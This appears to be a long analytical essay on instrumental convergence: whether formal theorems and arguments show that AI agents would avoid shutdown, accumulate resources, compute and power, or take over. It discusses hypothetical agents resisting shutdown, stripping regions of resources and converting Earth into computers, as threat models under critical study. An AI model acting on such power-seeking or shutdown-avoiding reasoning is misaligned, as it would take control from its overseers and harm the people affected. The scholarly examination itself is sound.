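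Thorstad applies his point about the old lady to shutdown. An agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down, even though most ways of reassigning those values among the states would make it stay on. He doubts that a reasonably well-trained agent could easily have ended up with one of the reassigned sets of values.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, so not every shuffle is equally likely, but they suspect that rewards which give no incentive for harmful power-seeking may be hard to specify. The theorem does not establish this engineering claim. It can support the warning that if training misses its target, and the error has nothing to do with shutdown, the resulting goal will more often favour staying on than switching off, because more goals do. Thorstad would reply that errors in training are not random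 either.

He also has a counterexample, called Dreamland, which applies the theorem literally. It replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so most reward functions favour going in. Accepting this conclusion would mean there is an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but that means giving up the method of counting states, which was the reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

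Defenders' better reply is that the number of states depends on how finely somebody chose to describe the world, and that what matters is how many outcomes the agent could plausibly value differently. An agent that stays on might cure a disease, fill a warehouse with paperclips or do nothing. The differences between these outcomes would matter greatly under many goals, whereas the difference between the 400th sheep and the 401st would matter under few. This reply rescues the argument about shutdown, but only by assuming something about which differences agents care about, and the theorem was supposed to work without such assumptions.

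Thorstad also objects that the theorem doesn't show that agents would seek so much power that people permanently lost control, which the usual fears require. Turner and colleagues prove that agents tend to keep options open, but only conjecture that very patient ones would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Someone who wants to save the whales also has a reason to put herself in a better position to achieve her goals, and people don't worry about that. Keeping options open might even be a reason to leave people alone because, as Gallow points out, a world without other agents could offer fewer choices.

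### Taking resources from a place one doesn't care about

A theorem about resources needs a model that contains some. Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. At every step the agent allocates its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each, and the resources allocated to a region determine which actions are available there. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The model treats technology as a resource too, since a machine can make new actions possible. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region:

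U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

An agent is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally. It would then act there only to achieve something elsewhere. To explain when it would do so, Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on what they call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in a region that returns all the resources invested in it and some extra. For example, building solar panels uses energy, but the panels later generate more than was used.

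The first theorem is that an agent loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch in a region it is indifferent to, as long as this doesn't tie up resources it needs elsewhere. So at least one of its best plans produces new resources there. The second theorem is that if the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere, every one of its best plans produces resources in that region. The third theorem extends this to regions the agent cares about a little. Suppose the agent could achieve 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and 130 with them. Suppose also that the difference between the best and worst states of the region is worth 20 to it. The gain of 30 is more than any harm it could do there by its own standards, so it will go after the resources. If that difference were 40, the theorem would not determine what the agent does.

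These theorems show only that the agent produces some new resources in the region, which could mean putting up a single solar panel. To show something closer to plunder, Benson-Tilsen and Soares build a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which every region is a string of 0s, 1s and Xs. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, permanently turning it into an X, or spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting for more than others. If one region counts for nothing, and there are enough 0s elsewhere to turn into 1s, the agent burns every bit in that region, or all but one. If the region does count for something, the agent still burns bits or turns them into 1s until at most one 0 remains.

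The conclusion depends on several assumptions. The agent can act in each region independently, and its values for the regions add up. Extra resources never harm it. It finds the best of all possible plans, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit is close to assuming that it knows everything. It also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent its destruction only crudely, by taking away its actions when certain regions enter certain states. If people in a region would resist, the model has to include their resistance in the results of the agent's actions, and taking that region's resources may then no longer bring a net gain.

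Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the results unsurprising, and compares the agent's indifference to his own lack of concern for the coffee beans he grinds every morning. He also points out that designers could give the human region of the Bit Universe a high weight, so that the agent would move resources into it from everywhere else. This is a fair reply to the claim that such agents would strip the human region of resources, but it does not make the region safe. An agent that gives the region a very high weight still turns its 0s into 1s, whether or not the inhabitants liked them as they were. The weight measures how much the agent cares about its own goals for the region, so designers would have to get those goals right as well.

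### Four ways of being more powerful

Tarsney wanted a result that did not depend on regions, or on rewards that add up over time. His agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events with at least three possible outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a "lottery", a probability for every outcome. The agent is more powerful at points in the tree where it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney gives four precise definitions of "wider" and asks how an agent with randomly drawn goals would choose between a more powerful and a less powerful position.

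| Relation | What the stronger position offers | How often the agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery in the weaker position, and at least one more | More than half the time |
| Interiority | Every lottery in the weaker position, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | With probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | At least half the time |
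| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | More than half the time |

Tarsney calls a form of power weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the stronger position as the weaker one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the stronger one, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each result must hold for every way of drawing the agent's goals that meets his impartiality conditions.

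Inclusion is strictly convergent because an agent in the stronger position can always do what it would have done in the weaker one, and for some goals the extra lottery is better. For other goals the extra lottery adds nothing, and the agent picks at random. Interiority removes those ties. Suppose the weaker position gives each of three outcomes a fixed one-third chance, and the stronger one lets the agent move up to five percentage points from any outcome to any other. Any agent that prefers one outcome to another can use this to make the preferred outcome more likely, so only an agent with no preferences is indifferent.

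Relabelling outcomes allows comparisons between positions that lead to different outcomes, such as the two sides of the fork, but it gives a weaker guarantee. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives the first outcome a 1/2 chance, the second 1/3 and the third 1/6. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the labels of the first two outcomes turns the upward lottery into the first downward one, so after relabelling, going down offers everything that going up does, plus a second lottery. But an agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second, so the odds are even. The second lottery doesn't change the odds because it appeals only to agents that would go down anyway.

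Tarsney argues that several of the usual convergent goals are special cases of inclusion or interiority. A destroyed agent has only one lottery, which is whatever happens without it. A surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has other options too. Similarly, an agent that receives free information can always ignore it and act as it would have anyway. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and compute may improve an agent's chances whatever its goal, which is what interiority requires. He admits that all three cases involve some idealization, and that the case of resources involves quite a lot. The case of survival is idealized partly because an idle machine that still exists may provoke reactions that a destroyed one would not.

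If one position is stronger than another in the sense of interiority, every agent with any preferences will accept some small risk to reach it. Suppose the weaker position is worth 0.60 to an agent, the stronger one 0.66, and a failed attempt 0. Trying is better as long as the chance of failure is below about 9%. With plain inclusion, a particular agent may gain nothing from the stronger position, and then it should not accept any risk.

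Agents may also care about how they act, which was one of Gallow's objections to earlier models. Tarsney concedes that this would rule out absolute convergence, since an agent might hate seeking power so much that it would never do so. He suspects that the weaker forms would still hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it. He leaves the proof to future work.

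### Why some positions cannot be ranked

All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so one position rarely offers everything that another does. A more useful measure of power would rank every position and predict which one an agent would probably choose, but Tarsney proves that no such measure exists unless we know more about the agent's goals.

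His proof compares two kinds of control, and an example with three outcomes shows how it works. In one position, the agent can remove any one outcome, leaving the other two with a 1/2 chance each. In the other, it can raise one outcome's chance to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An easily pleased agent, which values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0, does better in the first position. There it can remove the bad outcome and be certain of a good one, while in the second its chance is at most 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0, does better in the second position, where its chance of the good outcome is 3/5 instead of 1/2.

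| | Easily pleased agent | Hard-to-please agent |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one outcome | 1 | 1/2 |
| Boost one outcome | 4/5 | 3/5 |

The good outcomes can be picked entirely at random, so with a little noise added, both kinds of agent fit Tarsney's conditions. Most agents will choose to remove an outcome if most are easily pleased, and to boost one if most are hard to please. Any score that ranks one position above the other is therefore wrong for one of the two populations.

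Tarsney considers one natural candidate, which is to take every possible set of outcomes, find the highest probability the agent could give it, and average the results. This example has eight sets, counting the empty one. The position that allows removal scores about 0.69 and the one that allows boosting scores 0.65, so the score would wrongly predict that hard-to-please agents choose removal. Turner and colleagues' measure gives every state a number, but only because they first choose a distribution of goals. Someone with a different distribution in mind could rank the same states differently.

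### Near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks the theorems are most useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining something close to absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better than absolute power for an agent that maximizes expected utility, however easily it is satisfied. Absolute power also includes every kind of control, so there is no need to compare different kinds.

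Agents can't realistically be certain of getting the outcome they choose, but almost the same reasoning applies. Suppose an agent could bring about any outcome it chose with 98% probability, and its best outcome is worth 1 and its worst 0. Its position is then worth at least 0.98, so moving elsewhere could gain it at most 0.02. Anyone predicting its behaviour doesn't need to know which outcome it wants, or how many others it would be content with.

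Whether an agent should seek near-absolute power still depends on what it already has and on its chance of failure. If the hard-to-please agent can already raise the probability of its favourite outcome to 3/5, and a failed attempt is worth 0 to it, it should try as long as the chance of failure is below about 39%. The easily pleased agent that can already remove the one outcome it dislikes has nothing to gain, so it should take no risk. Tarsney makes the same two exceptions more generally: near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless they already have very good prospects or seeking it has very serious downsides.

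So the prediction depends heavily on the world the agent is in. If an AI system were so much more capable than everyone else that it had a good chance of controlling nearly everything, its exact goals would matter much less to a forecast. But Tarsney notes that in a world like the present one, even the most powerful people cannot get anything like absolute power, and seeking more is often dangerous and can mean giving up a quiet private life. He concludes that in such a world, knowing that power is a convergent instrumental goal may help relatively little in predicting what an agent will do.

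## Acquiring matter and energy

In his 2008 talk, Omohundro listed the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy, meaning energy that can still do work. A charged battery has plenty of free energy and a flat one has hardly any. He argued that more of these resources would help with almost any goal. The prediction that most agents would gather as much as they could requires more than this. In full, the argument has four premises:

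1. Acting and thinking both use matter and free energy.
2. With mature technology, an agent can turn almost any matter and energy into something that serves its goal.
3. However much an agent already uses, a little more would let it achieve its goal slightly better.
4. By the agent's own standards, getting more costs less than the improvement is worth.

Hardly anyone disputes that acting and thinking use energy. The claim that technology would make most matter useful is more ambitious, since most agents today have no use for most matter. A chess program, for example, can do nothing with a tonne of basalt. Bostrom argues that an agent with mature technology could turn rock and sunlight into living things, computers that run its mind faster and for longer, or backup systems and defences, and that such projects could easily use up more than one planet.

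Bostrom argues that the value of resources depends on what an agent can do with them, and that mature technology makes a great deal possible. He is responding to the natural guess that a superintelligence with no competitors might stop acquiring resources once it had enough hardware to run its mind and perhaps a virtual world. People gather far more than they need to stay alive, but often for social reasons, such as status, friends and mates, which might not apply to such a machine. Bostrom's argument removes one reason to expect restraint, but a long list of possible uses doesn't show that an agent would want any of them.

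### One more joule

Arbital gives a sufficient condition for an agent to use every joule it can reach. The condition is that for every plan the agent could follow, another plan uses one more joule and has a higher expected utility. If the reachable universe holds a fixed amount of energy, then no plan that leaves some of it unused can be the best one, so the best plan, if there is one, uses all of it.

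Arbital applies the condition to its four imaginary superintelligences. With more energy, the paperclip maker could make more paperclips and the diamond maker more diamonds. A flourishing civilization could be slightly larger, or its members could live slightly longer. The probability that the button stays pressed can never exceed 1, but a plan that gives a probability of 0.999 is still worse than one that reaches 0.9999 by using up the mass-energy of another star. An agent may therefore keep acquiring resources even when there is a limit on how well it can do, if it can always get closer to the limit without reaching it.

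These examples show what an agent could do with a joule it already had. The condition is stricter because it involves comparing whole plans, including the work of getting the joule. Suppose a paperclip maker has 100 hours before a deadline, and each hour it spends building mines and power stations lets it make one more paperclip per hour afterwards. If it builds for 50 hours, it then makes 50 paperclips an hour for 50 hours, or 2,500. If it builds for 60 hours, it makes 60 an hour for only 40 hours, or 2,400. It makes the most paperclips if it stops building after 50 hours, even though more energy would still be useful to it.

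According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), an agent should divide its resources among its subsystems so that a little more would bring the same gain in each. By the same reasoning, the paperclip maker should gather until another hour of building would add no more paperclips than another hour of production. Arbital similarly allows that a paperclip maximizer would not tear down a working factory for its materials, at least until the factory had made all the paperclips it was going to make.

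For an agent with no deadline and no rivals, the comparison is much more one-sided. Arbital's figure of 10^55 paperclips assumes that the agent uses most of the mass-energy in the reachable stars. To beat that, a plan would have to make more paperclips, say 10^60, without gathering further resources. Arbital considers this unlikely, and simple arithmetic supports it. If a paperclip weighs a gram, turning the entire Earth into paperclips would produce only about 6 × 10^27 of them, which is less than one part in 10^27 of Arbital's figure.

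An agent that gathers all the energy it can reach doesn't have to use it soon. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic point out that the energy a computation requires is proportional to the temperature, and the universe is cooling. A joule saved until a much later era could power about 10^30 times as much computation. An agent that wanted to compute as much as possible might therefore do very little for a long time. But it would still have reasons to gather energy early, as Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* explains. Stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the light, and the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

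### How cheap expansion could be

Von Neumann probes are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find on the way. Bostrom argues that an agent could use them to gradually colonize much of the observable universe, if nobody else lived there, for the one-off cost of building and launching a single successful probe. If every probe made one copy of itself in each generation and none failed, 38 generations would produce more than one probe for each of the roughly 250 billion stars in the Milky Way. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes the later generations as economically free to the sender.

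Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated that about six hours of the sun's energy would be enough to start a much more ambitious project, sending probes from home to the whole reachable universe. They assume that the replicator, the part of the probe that copies itself, would weigh 30 grams. They point out that an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram, is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making more acorns. Their upper limit comes from a much more cautious 1980 design, which would weigh 500 tons and take 500 years to copy itself.

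Nearly all of a probe's weight at launch would be fuel and equipment for slowing down when it arrived, so the choice of engine makes an enormous difference:

| Engine for slowing down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Launch mass with a 30-gram replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms |

To slow down from 99% of light speed with a fission engine, the probe would have to start with a mass greater than Jupiter's.

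Six hours of the sun's energy is more than humanity would use in ten billion years at its present rate. Most of that energy is needed because the probes are aimed at so many galaxies at once. A single 35-tonne probe travelling at half the speed of light has about 5 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy, a little less than humanity uses in a year. Bostrom's argument requires only one probe, although expansion from a single probe would be slower.

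Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does and to automate any task. On that basis, they expect self-replicating machines to be plausible within a few thousand years. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) also accepts that expansion with probes is feasible and needs little energy, but warns that new discoveries in physics or cosmology could dramatically change that assessment.

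Even if interstellar exploration is feasible, it may not be worthwhile. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) argues that visiting thousands of dim red stars, let alone billions, would probably teach a civilization little, and that it might be afraid to release so many intelligent machines. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) adds that beings who live for a few thousand years at most would have little interest in stars that their probes could reach only after they died. Both arguments apply well to explorers who want knowledge within their lifetimes, but less well to a paperclip maximizer, which wants the matter itself and has no reason to value the billionth star less than the first.

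A paperclip maximizer would have reason to worry about releasing so many machines, because a probe whose goal had changed could become a competitor. According to Arbital, prevention would take few resources, since an agent could encrypt the instructions for replication. A copying error would then make them unreadable instead of producing a slightly different probe that worked. But encryption would not help if the original design contained a mistake, because every copy would inherit it.

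### An agent that cares only about its home planet

Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would have reasons to gather resources elsewhere. It could use them to build computers to work out how to use the planet's own resources better, or to build ever stronger defences around it. It could also bring matter and energy home, though Arbital notes that this would limit how far it could usefully go. A probe would have to reach a galaxy and its cargo would have to get back before the expansion of the universe separated that galaxy from the home planet for good. An agent that didn't care where its paperclips were could also use galaxies from which nothing could return.

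Each further expansion would benefit the home planet less, since the tenth layer of defences presumably adds less safety than the first. Bostrom accepts that the added benefit might fall steeply, but replies that acquiring more resources would also keep getting easier, so the expansion might continue indefinitely.

An agent might also discount future gains exponentially. Because nothing travels faster than light, the volume of space it can reach grows only with the cube of time, which is much slower than exponential growth. It may therefore seem that expansion must eventually stop being worthwhile.

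Bostrom points out that the costs of later expansion also lie in the future, so the agent discounts them too. If a probe launched in year T costs C and brings in R after another d years, its value today is

γ^T × (γ^d × R − C)

where γ is again the fraction of its value that a gain keeps after each step of delay, here a year. The launch date changes the size of the result but not whether it is positive or negative. If a probe is worth launching now, an identical one with the same prospects is worth launching in 100 million years.

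But a high discount rate can prevent the agent from launching the first probe. Suppose that after 100 years, a probe brings in 1,000 times the resources used to launch it. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that return is worth 7.6 times those resources at the time of launch. At 10% a year, it is worth only 7% of them, so the agent should not launch. Bostrom says that a very high discount rate could discourage a superintelligence from investing in a technology.

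Even a low discount rate matters over very long journeys. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away. At a rate of 0.01% a year, an agent would divide the value of anything it gained there by more than 10^100, so nothing in that galaxy could justify sending a probe straight to it. The same agent might still find it worthwhile to spread from star to star, because each step would bring gains much sooner.

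### Thirty-two paperclips

An agent could have reason to keep gathering resources even when its goal looks as if it could be finished. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification, and replace any that don't. A check is useful only because it might reveal a fault the agent could correct, and that becomes less likely each time. But if the agent has nothing better to do and checking has no downside for the agent, it will keep checking and keep gathering resources to do so.

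The same reasoning applies to Gallow's milk-delivering agent, which is in a hurry only until the delivery. After that, it could gather resources to check that the milk had arrived.

*Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book, says that an agent with a goal of making ten paperclips always gains more by trying to become more certain than by stopping. The summary omits the condition about the effort and resources this takes, and a worked example shows how much that condition matters.

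Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it has failed. Each unit of resources it uses for checking and repairs halves that chance. Getting a unit reduces the agent's utility by 0.001, on a scale where achieving the goal adds 1.

| Unit | Chance of failure afterwards | Gain from the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.025 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 0.63% | 0.0063 |
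| 5 | 0.31% | 0.0031 |
| 6 | 0.16% | 0.0016 |
| 7 | 0.08% | 0.0008 |

The sixth unit improves the agent's chances by 0.0016 and costs 0.001, so the agent buys it. The seventh would add only 0.0008, so the agent stops at six. If units were free, the agent would buy the seventh and every later one too, because even the hundredth would improve its chances slightly, by less than one in 10^31.

An agent may stop acquiring resources even when each unit uses up very little of its goal's value. If a unit uses up a trillionth of that value, the agent acquires 36 units, only six times as many as it would if a unit used up a thousandth. The number grows slowly because each unit halves the chance of failure, so the gains shrink quickly. If the chance of failure instead fell to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its original level, the agent would acquire nine units at a thousandth each and about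 316,000 at a trillionth each. How much such an agent acquires therefore depends on how quickly the benefits of checking shrink, as well as on how much value each unit uses up.

The example can also be used to test Bostrom's suggestion that expansion might go on indefinitely because costs keep falling. Suppose the first unit costs 0.001 and the cost then halves with each unit, just as the gain does. The agent never stops, because the cost always stays below the gain. If the cost falls by only 10% with each unit, the agent buys seven units and stops. So expansion continues indefinitely only if costs fall at least as fast as returns. If no technology can bring the cost below some minimum above zero, an agent with returns like these will eventually stop.

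An agent that cares only about having 32 paperclips would mind gathering more resources only if doing so made it less likely that 32 good paperclips existed. It would not mind the effort or using up a star. A cost of 0.001 could be a one in a thousand chance that the next expedition causes an accident that destroys the paperclips. So even this agent would have a reason to stop once the risk of gathering resources was greater than the risk of having miscounted.

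Agents with several goals have more to lose. Thorstad considers what would lead such an agent to accept the disempowerment of humanity for the sake of its other goals. One possibility, which he calls rapid swamping, is that the agent cares so much about some goals that the progress it could realistically make on them outweighs the harm. He accepts that training may give AI systems somewhat mistaken goals, but thinks that those who expect goals this extreme need to give more evidence.

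### Which premise carries the weight

Bostrom limits his conclusion about unlimited acquisition to a singleton, a superintelligence with no rival able to resist it. He says that agents may often find it isn't worth acquiring more resources if they lack the technology to do so easily or to turn the resources into something useful. The same may be true of agents competing with others of similar power. If others have already taken the resources within reach, an agent that starts late may have nowhere left to expand. These limits apply to every current AI system, because none can build a self-reproducing probe and people already own the power stations and mines.

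Of the four premises, the argument depends most on the one about the drawbacks of acquiring more resources. Thinking and acting certainly use energy, and it is plausible that mature technology could make most matter useful for most purposes. For many goals, a little more would also always help, but for some of them it would help so little that almost any drawback would outweigh the benefit.

Suppose launching a probe carries a 1% risk of destroying everything an agent has made. The agent that wants 32 paperclips, and has already reduced its chance of failure to 0.16%, should not launch, because even all the matter in the universe could raise its chance of success by at most 0.16 percentage points. A paperclip maximizer that values each paperclip equally should launch even if the probe has only a one in a million chance of success, because it would be risking at most 6 × 10^27 paperclips for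 an average return of 10^49.

Bostrom claims that an extremely wide range of goals would lead a singleton to acquire resources without limit. This depends on the singleton giving up almost nothing to get them. If it has to give up a small but significant amount, the claim still holds for a patient agent whose goal is always much better served by more matter, but anyone who applies the claim to a particular system has to show that the system has such a goal.

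## Acquiring computing power and thinking better

Compute, short for computing power, means the hardware and energy available for calculation. The general argument for acquiring resources applies to compute, since computers are made of matter and run on energy. A more specific argument is that every agent that plans has to calculate, whereas only an agent that makes things out of iron needs iron. If more calculation would improve an agent's plans, the agent has a reason to want compute, whatever its goals are.

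### What more calculation buys

More compute can let an agent think faster, search through more options, run copies of itself and check its work. Arbital lists fast serial hardware, which performs steps one after another, separately from large quantities of parallel hardware, which performs many steps at once. The distinction matters because some steps cannot start until others have finished. Suppose a calculation takes 100 hours on one processor, and 5 of those hours consist of steps that must happen in order. With N processors it takes

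5 + 95/N hours

Ten processors cut the time to 14.5 hours and a hundred cut it to just under 6, but a million would still take 5 hours. To finish sooner than that, the agent needs faster processors or a better method.

Speed matters most when opportunities expire. For example, an agent that wants to reach distant galaxies has to get to them before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach. Arbital also notes that an agent that will think about technology at all should usually do so early, because it can then use each invention more often.

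A wider search helps when an agent can recognize a good answer but can't reliably produce one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99%. But attempts by copies of one program are not independent. If the copies all lack the same crucial idea, a million of them may do no better than one. For the same reason, a copy that checks another's work will probably miss whatever the other missed.

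Copies can also interfere with each other. Arbital warns that parts of an agent's thinking with different goals could waste resources on internal conflict, though it expects a mature agent to prevent this using few resources. It also suggests that, where centralized computing is more efficient, an agent would do its thinking in a few large clusters and send the results where they were needed. So an agent could want a lot of compute without wanting a computer in every factory.

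### Wanting compute without knowing why

An agent can reason its way to seeking computing power only if it knows that it is a program and that it does better with more hardware, as Yudkowsky requires. It must also see a way to get more hardware.

The other route Arbital allows for is a habit that training has rewarded. Suppose programmers move a system to a larger machine whenever it reports running slowly, and the system then does better at its tasks. Training will reinforce the reports, and after enough rounds the system may make them out of habit, without representing itself as a program.

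An agent that seeks computing power because it reasons that more would help should behave differently from one that seeks it out of habit. The first should stop asking when more would not help, and should notice unfamiliar ways of getting it. The second might request a larger machine to add two numbers, yet ignore an idle data centre because nothing like it came up in training. Observers therefore need to know why an AI agent took extra computing time before they predict what it will do elsewhere.

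A habit of seeking more computing power could still be convergent in a looser sense. If larger machines improve performance at nearly every task developers train systems to do, systems trained for very different tasks could all learn to seek them. This would depend on the training, and a developer who never rewarded a system for getting more hardware would have less reason to expect the habit.

### Hardware, algorithms and intelligence

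More hardware lets an agent do more calculation, and a better algorithm reduces the calculation a task needs. For example, finding one name in an alphabetical list of a billion could take a billion steps if the agent reads from the top, but it takes about 30 if the agent checks the middle of the list and discards the wrong half each time. An agent would need a machine about 33 million times as fast to get the same improvement from hardware.

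Bostrom counts better algorithms as a kind of technology, since they turn a given input into more of what the agent wants. The difference between better algorithms and more hardware matters to anyone worried about conflict over resources. An agent can adopt a better algorithm without depriving anyone of anything, but two agents can't both use all of a data centre's capacity, so an agent that wants more capacity has to build, buy, rent or take it. Even if most agents would want to think better, it doesn't follow that they would want everyone's computers.

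Better algorithms can either reduce or increase an agent's demand for hardware. If the agent's task can be finished, a better algorithm may let it finish with fewer processors. If the task is open-ended, each processor achieves more, so the agent may have a stronger reason to get another one.

An agent might become more intelligent by acquiring computing power or by thinking better, and it could use that intelligence to make itself more intelligent still. As noted on Arbital, every problem raises the further problem of how to solve it efficiently, which an agent may or may not find worth working on. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the general issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much an agent gains by using its improved abilities to improve them further.

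How much an agent can gain from improving itself depends on how the gains change from one round to the next. Suppose the first round makes it 10% more capable. If every later round adds another 10%, the agent is about 117 times as capable after 50 rounds. If each round adds half as large a percentage as the one before, it never gets more than about 21% better than it was originally. In the second case, the agent would soon do better to stop improving itself and work on its goal. Yudkowsky treated the shape of this growth curve as an open question and asked people on each side to state their proposed curves formally so that they could be tested against historical evidence.

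### When an agent would rather think less

Bostrom expects many types of agent to seek cognitive enhancement, because better decisions make success more likely, but he gives several reasons why an agent might not. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. Learning takes time and effort, and what the agent learns takes up storage and processing. Some agents may also value ignorance of certain facts for its own sake, as people do when they avoid hearing how a film ends.

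Other people's reactions can also make intelligence a disadvantage. Bostrom mentions strategic commitments, signalling and others' preferences about what an agent knows. A company might lend its computers only to a program simple enough for its engineers to understand. A program that wanted to keep using them would then have a reason to stay that simple.

His best-known example is the sea squirt larva, which swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. It has less need for complex information processing once it stops moving. An artificial agent could be in a similar position once it has designed the best factory it can and only has to keep the machines running. It might keep enough compute to deal with accidents and devote the rest to production.

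Bostrom also says that a rational agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly in the special case where its final goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Being first could give it a decisive advantage, which would let it shape the future of life from Earth and the use of all reachable cosmic resources according to its preferences.

A small improvement can be worth a great deal to such an agent. Suppose more compute raises its chance of being first by one percentage point, and it would get almost nothing by coming second. The gain is then about 1% of the value of everything it could do with the reachable universe. If an agent with a bounded goal already has a 99% chance of success and would be certain to succeed if it came first, the same increase gains it at most 1% of the remaining 1%, or 0.0001 on a scale where success is worth 1.

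The case also requires that a lead in intelligence be enough to win control. Coming first is worth much less if several agents improve at about the same rate, or if the leader still depends on hardware that others can switch off. Bostrom claims that enhancement is very valuable "at least in this special case", so its value in other cases depends on the agent's circumstances.

### How much the next computer adds

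How much compute an agent should get depends heavily on how quickly the returns diminish. They hardly diminish for calculating digits of pi. The fastest known methods calculate n digits in a number of steps roughly proportional to n × (log n)³, and the logarithm grows very slowly, so an agent that has calculated 100 trillion digits could calculate about eight times as many with ten times the compute.

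Extra compute helps much less with planning several moves ahead. If every position in a game allows 30 moves, a program that examines all of them needs 30 times as much compute to look one move further ahead. Ten times as much compute extends its view by only about two thirds of a move, however far ahead it already looks. Good programs ignore most of the moves, so they need less extra compute for each further move, but the amount they need still multiplies with depth. In noughts and crosses, which has fewer than 6,000 legal positions, any modern computer can find the best move in every position, so more compute wouldn't improve its play.

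| Task | What ten times the compute adds |
|---|---|
| Calculating pi, after 100 trillion digits | About eight times as many digits |
| Looking ahead with 30 moves per position | About two thirds of a move |
| Playing noughts and crosses | Nothing |

Language models show similar patterns when given more compute at the time of use. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let a model try repeatedly to fix real software bugs. It fixed 15.9% of them in a single attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts, an average gain of about 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase in attempts. Automatic tests could identify the successful attempts. On tasks without such tests, methods for picking the right answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

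More thinking can even make the answer worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which language models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. One type of task added irrelevant details to a simple counting question, and some models became more distracted by the details the longer they reasoned. An agent that can't tell when to stop thinking may therefore do worse with more compute, though this is not a reason to refuse free compute, since an agent could leave it idle.

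Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.05 to an agent's expected utility, and paying for each processor lowers it by one millionth. The agent should stop at about 21,700 processors, because paying for the next one would lower its utility by more than the processor raised it. If processors were a thousand times cheaper, it should stop at about 21.7 million. In both cases, it gives up about 0.022 of utility to pay for them. So an agent with returns like these doesn't spend more on compute as hardware gets cheaper, but halving the price doubles the number of processors it wants. With cheap enough hardware, it could want more computers than people would want it to have.

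The agent that wants digits of pi has no such stopping point. Each extra processor adds almost as much as the last one did, so the agent should keep expanding until it runs out of time or material, or until adding another processor would mean computing fewer digits overall. The example is convenient for showing that an agent might want unlimited compute, but it is quite unusual.

### Minsky's machine and the Riemann hypothesis

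In Minsky's thought experiment, an AI turns the Earth into computers to help it prove the Riemann hypothesis, a task that can be finished. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, which credits the idea only "possibly" to Minsky, describes a version in which the AI uses all the matter in the solar system and exterminates humanity in the process. Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Bostrom used a similar scenario in his 2014 book.

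The scenario requires an agent that cares only about getting the proof, that expects a planet's worth of hardware to help more than anything else it could do, and that has the power to take the planet. Such an agent would convert the planet into hardware for even a small increase in the chance of a proof, because nothing it destroyed would matter to it.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

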